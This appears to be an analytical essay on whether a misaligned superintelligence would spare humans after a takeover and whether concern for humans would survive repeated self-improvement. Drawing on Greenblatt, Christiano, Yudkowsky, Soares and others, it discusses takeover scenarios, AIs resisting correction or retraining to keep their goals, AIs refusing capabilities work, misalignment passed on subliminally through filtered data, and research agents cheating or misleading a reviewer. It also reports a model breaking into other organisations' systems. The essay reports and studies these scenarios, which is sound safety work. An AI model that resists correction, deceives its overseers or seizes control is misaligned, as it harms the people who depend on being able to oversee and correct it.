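If value is linear in resources, a superintelligence that gives human welfare a weight of 0.01 maximises x + 0.01h, where x is the resources it uses for its own goals and h is the resources it gives to humans. Each unit it gives to humans adds 0.01 and subtracts 1, so it gives them nothing. It would still give them nothing if the weight were 0.99.

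If value is logarithmic, the superintelligence maximises ln(x) + 0.01 ln(h), where x is its own share and h is the humans' share. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and the first small amounts given to humans are worth a great deal. The best split is where a little more for either side adds the same value, which means 1/x = 0.01/h. Humans then get 0.99 of the 100 units, or about 1 percent.

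A square root is in between, because returns diminish more slowly than with a logarithm.

| How value grows with resources | Humans' share at a weight of 0.01 | Humans' share at a weight of one billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing | nothing |
| Square root | 0.01% | a billionth of a billionth |
| Logarithmic | about 1% | one billionth |

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI valued resources logarithmically, giving people a weight of one billionth would be enough for it to leave them more than twice that share. If value instead grew with the square root of resources, the same weight would leave them far too little. So to predict whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them, we also need to know how quickly the value it places on extra resources diminishes.

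One commenter on Greenblatt's post illustrated this objection with fruit. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1 percent of it towards apples. If an AI could colonise billions of galaxies, a billionth of its resources might be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

Greenblatt answered that he means concern that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. This is different from valuing human survival at a fixed amount. Suppose a system values every unit of resources for its own projects equally, and values our survival as much as 0.01 units. If it has 100 units and would lose a billionth of them by sparing us, it would lose 0.0000001 units, so it spares us. If it could reach a trillion times as much, and the delay from sparing us still lost it a billionth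 of the total, it would lose 100,000 units, so it would not spare us.

Greenblatt argues that the kind of concern he describes is natural by pointing to people. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Several commenters see this as a human peculiarity that a superintelligence has no reason to share. There is very little evidence either way, since nobody can test a present-day model by giving it a real choice with such high stakes.

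### Concern for what humans want

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak creatures themselves want. He thinks humans would give such creatures more than a millionth of their resources, and he finds it surprising how confident Soares and Yudkowsky are that AIs would give less than a trillionth. Yudkowsky has attributed human kindness to several accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy. But Christiano thinks that if kindness can arise in so many ways, it is probably not very rare.

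Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. Even keen conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise preserve an altered version of us.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose that an AI does care slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might instead hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations,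 not predictions.

In a book chapter about humans who are aligned with ants, Conitzer similarly distinguishes looking after ants well by our standards from doing what the ants would want by their own concepts.

Christiano answers that people who try to help a creature usually stop if it objects. Humans can say that they don't want to die, and an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to respect that. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would kill us through misguided kindness. Soares said the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano's argument is a weaker answer to Soares's worry about losing control, because an AI that listened to our objections could still guide us, step by step, to a future we would never have chosen.

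### Would it trade with us?

People who hope trade would keep protecting humans often rely on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky's example has two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

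Under comparative advantage, two countries that trade are both better off than they would be without trade, but the principle doesn't guarantee that either will have enough to live on. Suppose an AI does in one second what takes a person a day, and costs $3.60 an hour to run. Nobody who could hire the AI would pay the person more than a tenth of a cent for the day's work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars arrived. The land and sunlight that feed a person could also be worth more to the AI than anything the person produces.

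*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so people can specialise in different work, and that people will control the wealth automation creates. The first point could hold for a long time in work such as sport and companionship, where customers may want a human, but those customers need an income too. The second point assumes that people would keep their property, which is what is in doubt.

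Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't protect property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines that the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to produce wine or cloth. He would still divide the work efficiently. But in Ricardo's model, a country that doesn't trade can support itself, whereas the Portuguese here would die if they refused. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that one side may do even better by killing the other and taking its goods. Commenters there also argued about whether European colonists traded much with Native Americans. The colonists did trade a lot with them, but also took most of their land.

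Trade is therefore most useful to people who already have some protection, as *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also concludes. The philosopher Will MacAskill wants to create that protection in advance. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes paying AI systems for their work, building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them, and training the systems to be very risk-averse.

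Whether an AI would rebel also depends on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it can have 1 unit for certain under a contract, or rebel with a 5 percent chance of getting 100 units and a 95 percent chance of getting nothing. If the AI values resources linearly, rebelling is worth 5 on average, so it rebels. If it values them by their square root, rebelling is worth only 0.5, so it keeps the contract. But even the second AI would rebel if its chance of success were 50 percent. Such a contract could help while people could still enforce it, but it wouldn't restrain a superintelligence that was nearly certain to win.

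### What might training on human writing leave behind?

Models learn from human writing that expresses concern for others, and developers reward them for treating users well. This training might leave a superintelligence with some real concern for humans. Christiano thinks these pressures towards kindness look at least as strong as the ones that acted on our ancestors. Even a little of this concern might be enough for a superintelligence to spare humans, if it were the right kind.

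In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them. A novelist can write a convincing saint without becoming one. They also deny that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time must be 95 percent nice. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the wish for novelty, so it makes everyone repeat the same best day forever. They use this example to show how much damage one missing value could do, though they don't expect this particular outcome.

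The novelist comparison is fair for a model that only predicts text. It is less convincing for a model that developers have also trained to act, because that training rewards what the model does as well as what it can describe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more considerate to each other than to outsiders, which suggests that training can produce concern for some parties but not for everyone.

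The book made these arguments familiar to a much wider audience. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and said the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was correct. In another review, Adler compared the problem it describes to landing a spacecraft on Mars, because engineers can only approximate the conditions before the real attempt. This weakens the reassurance people take from well-behaved chatbots, since no chatbot has yet been in a position to take over the world.

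Greenblatt made the most specific criticism, about the second half of the title. He thinks an AI takeover would be terrible, but finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die.

### Humans as a threat

People could threaten a superintelligence's plans without switching it off. Soares points out that a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

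Killing humans probably wouldn't be much easier than guarding them for a system already in complete control. One critic of Soares's post calculated that several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the available resources. Christiano agrees that humans would pose hardly any danger to a very powerful AI. He is more worried about weaker systems, which might have to make threats and carry them out, or might be unable to make humans harmless without killing them.

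Competition between AIs could also make sparing us a much greater disadvantage. A few days' delay would barely matter to a single AI in control of everything, but it could make an AI at war with an equal lose. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Systems that all cared very little about us might fight over the planet we live on, which complicates the hope that many systems of similar ability would keep each other in check.

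Greenblatt observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people early could provoke a stronger response. Commenters replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, which an AI might not need. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the danger would change over time. An AI's need for human labor would protect people only until robots could do the work. If people could still fight back then, the AI would have more to gain by killing them.

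### How many would die, and what would be left?

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry about a 25 percent chance of human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial growth, and smaller parts to the takeover itself and to AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

He calls these low-effort notes, and the figures depend heavily on one guess. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would be enough at 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives 68 percent. One commenter put the first figure at no more than 15 percent, which would reduce the result to at most 12 percent. Both he and the commenter include the possibility that aliens, or others with resources to offer, would reward the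 AI for preserving us, which neither can test.

Extinction is less likely if sparing humans takes few resources and the AI is slightly kind, but these conditions do much less to prevent people from losing control and nearly all resources. Greenblatt's estimates assume an AI takeover, so people have already lost control. An AI that gave humans a billionth of everything would also keep the rest, which he expects to make the future much worse. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that humanity ending up in a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

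How much would be lost depends on what the AI did with its share. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome minds that surpass ours one day, but doubt that a rushed superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. A Mindplex reviewer complained that their book hardly mentions his favourite argument for building superintelligence. The closest he found was a question about whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful death for humanity. Even if it were, the people who died would still have lost their lives.

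## Would concern for humans survive repeated self-improvement?

Even if training gives the first system real concern for humans, superintelligence might arrive fifty generations later. People's safety would then depend on what that later system cares about, and nobody will have trained it the way they trained the first.

### Why a system would try to keep its goals

An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. The physicist Max Tegmark asks in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. You would refuse, because killing them is terrible by your present standards, even if you would be happy with it afterwards. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals for this reason. In his example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013),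 a chess robot resists people who want it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

There are exceptions. Omohundro thought that a very poor system might take a marketer's money to promote the marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept altered goals to avoid destruction. But these systems would still be judging the change by their existing goals, giving up part of what they want to keep the rest.

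By this reasoning, a system that cared about people would try to make sure its successors did too, but the same reasoning applies to a system that is indifferent to people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined won't necessarily become kinder. A system whose concern for humans was slightly wrong would also have a reason to resist correction.

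### Passing on a goal that nobody has written down

Omohundro's robot has a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and a successor could receive a copy. Language models have no such formula, and any concern they have for people is spread across billions of numbers that also store grammar, chemistry and everything else the models have learned.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that a human or an AI may not fully understand its own goals. If it can't write out exactly what it wants, it can't easily guarantee that a successor will want the same thing. It can't just list the right actions instead, because the successor is useful only if it can learn things and use skills that its predecessor lacks.

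Omohundro expected self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he noted that a robot meant to play both chess and checkers has to decide how to weigh one against the other. A system that cares about both people's safety and their freedom faces a similar decision. It could sincerely try to clarify its concern for people and still settle on a balance that most people would hate.

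### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent that knows its goal exactly faces a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" is their word for an agent creating a similar or slightly better agent, which creates another, and so on. *Tiling Agents*, a short explanation of the idea, says that in a purely logical setting, one agent can trust the next if it can prove that the next one's conclusions will be true.

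A hypothetical agent acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule.

1. The parent can't predict everything the successor will do, because the successor is cleverer.
2. It does know that the successor will do only what it has proved safe from the same axioms.
3. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore prove that anything these axioms prove safe really is safe.
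4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets in the way. If a set of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. Axioms that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including the false ones.
5. So if the axioms are consistent, the parent can't prove in general that they are reliable, and it can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

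The parent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since stronger axioms can often prove that weaker ones are reliable. But each successor would then need weaker axioms than its parent, which is odd for a process meant to improve the system.

The obstacle won't stop anyone from building AI systems. Mathematicians trust their axioms without having proved them reliable, and AI companies test their models instead of proving theorems about them. But testing leaves some chance of a mistake with each successor, and even if that chance is acceptable once, it may add up to an unacceptable risk over a long line of successors.

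### How small losses compound

Suppose each system keeps 99 percent of its predecessor's concern for humans. After 50 generations, 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, is left.

| Kept per generation | Left after 10 generations | Left after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

How bad a fall to 60 percent would be depends on what the number means. If it is the weight a system gives to harm, a fall from 1 to 0.6 may not matter much. In the earlier example, where the harmless plan achieves 99 units and the other does 50 units of harm, a system with a weight of 1 rejects the harmful plan unless it achieves more than 149 units. With a weight of 0.6, the limit is 129. But if 99 percent is the chance that a successor cares at all, there is a 40 percent chance that the fiftieth system is completely indifferent.

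*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) presents a formal model in which an agent that doesn't always choose the best available action can modify itself in ways that make its alignment deteriorate exponentially. An agent that merely lacks knowledge does not have this problem.

The figures in the table assume that every generation loses the same share, that the losses are independent, and that nobody corrects them. These are strong assumptions. Generations trained by the same method will probably share its mistakes, so the losses might nearly all happen at once or keep going in the same direction. Later systems may also be better than earlier ones at passing on their goals.

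Correction makes the biggest difference. Suppose again that each generation loses 1 percent of its concern for humans, but people then compare the new system with a fixed standard and restore a tenth of the total shortfall. Concern then levels off at about 92 percent of the original level. If they restore half, it levels off at about 99 percent.

This works only if the standard stays fixed. If people compare each system only with the one before it, they will see a loss of 1 percent every time and may never notice the total.

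### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If goals are this hard to pass on, a sensible AI might decide not to build a successor. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens its AI creator for the same reasons that it threatens people. This would apply whether or not the AI creator cared about humans.

He imagines a system that people trained to make paperclips, but which came to value bending metal because that earned it rewards. It trains a better system with the same rewards. The new system discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The new system is better by the measure of the original reward, but the first system wanted bent metal and has created a powerful rival.

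Salib says the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving themselves, and giving a successor the goals they want it to have. He thinks they will probably gain them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument about risk, very few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

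*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* replies that an AI has some advantages people lack, since it could inspect itself, experiment on copies, and move to better hardware without changing how it thinks. Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but thinks a large increase in speed might itself change a system's priorities. Others suggested that an AI could improve in small steps and go back if its goals began to change. Salib, posting as petersalib, answered that a system whose goals had already changed would not want to go back.

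The same reply also says that extra power may be worth the risk, which seems right for some systems. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of achieving its goal, a successor with the same goal would have an 80 percent chance, and a successor with a different goal would have no chance. The AI should build a successor if the chance of passing on its goal is above one in eight. But if the AI already has an 80 percent chance, it needs to be at least 80 percent sure of passing on its goal, even if a successor with that goal would be certain to succeed. So Salib's argument is strongest for a system that is already likely to achieve its goal. A system that cared about people and worked happily with them might be very cautious, while an indifferent one that expected people to replace it soon would have less to lose.

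The biggest gap in the argument is that people may not give the AI a choice. Salib concedes that humans could continue improving AI themselves, and that his argument doesn't cover tool-like systems with no model of their own goals. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that current systems guarantee their own replacement by helping to build their successors. They help anyway, and at Anthropic they already lead about a quarter of that work. Even if most systems refused, a company could use one that didn't.

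### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also inherit things that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

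The main condition is that the teacher and student start as the same model. According to Cloud and colleagues, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its internal numbers towards the teacher's, which can bring other traits along. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two different models, OLMo and Qwen. Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by learning from a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions, but a student built on a different model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

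More recent work suggests that a shared starting point helps greatly but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists, using small models called Pythia. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19 percent did, typically by less than one point.

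Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained the whole student instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also tended to disappear if the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, so the first finding doesn't hold everywhere. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

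Misalignment can pass from one model to another, as a liking for cats can. When Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, students that learned only from its filtered lists of numbers sometimes gave misaligned answers, such as recommending murder or endorsing the elimination of humanity. So a model with a hidden flaw might pass it on through data that looks clean, and a caring model might pass on some of its concern without anyone writing it down. Both are much more likely while a company builds new models from the same base. When it trains a base model from scratch, most of this inheritance probably stops, and people have to instil concern again.

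People may be able to catch some of these traits by looking inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies them from how training changed the student's internal numbers, without needing the training data.

### Can correction keep pace?

AI systems might also do much of the correcting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and seeking power. The agents invented training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and kept what worked. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

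Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. As Chen and colleagues note, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The most relevant experiment had a weaker model correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. On an automated audit of the ten problems, the resulting model scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

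That is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment is only weak evidence about correcting a far more capable successor. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

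People chose the ten problems and the tests, which gave the agents a fixed standard. Such a standard stops losses from compounding, but only the losses that the tests measure. Chen and colleagues expect that harder problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer to check. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to measure.

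### What speed changes

The losses in the table depend on the number of generations, not years. Speed still matters because some ways of discovering a problem take a fixed time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If each generation took a year, the company could still fix such a problem before the next model. If each generation took six weeks, about five more would have followed, and the faulty model might have helped to build all of them. Automated researchers would also get faster, but they couldn't shorten the months of ordinary use in which some problems first show up.

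The slow takeoff Christiano expects would leave more time, but people could also lose out gradually, without any AI seizing power or wanting to harm anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people can put less pressure on them by withholding labour or taxes. These changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ few people can use their wealth to influence governments, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less need to listen to voters.

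An obvious criticism is that people would see this coming and stop it. If AI systems did what people wanted, everyone would have an excellent adviser, and voters could tax AI companies or keep certain decisions for humans while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that knowing about a problem doesn't remove the pressure to compete. A company that kept its human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a country might hesitate to slow down alone.

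The criticism is strongest if AI systems care about people in general. A system that faithfully served only its owner could help that owner stop depending on everyone else, so the concern that has to survive fifty generations must also extend to people other than the owner.
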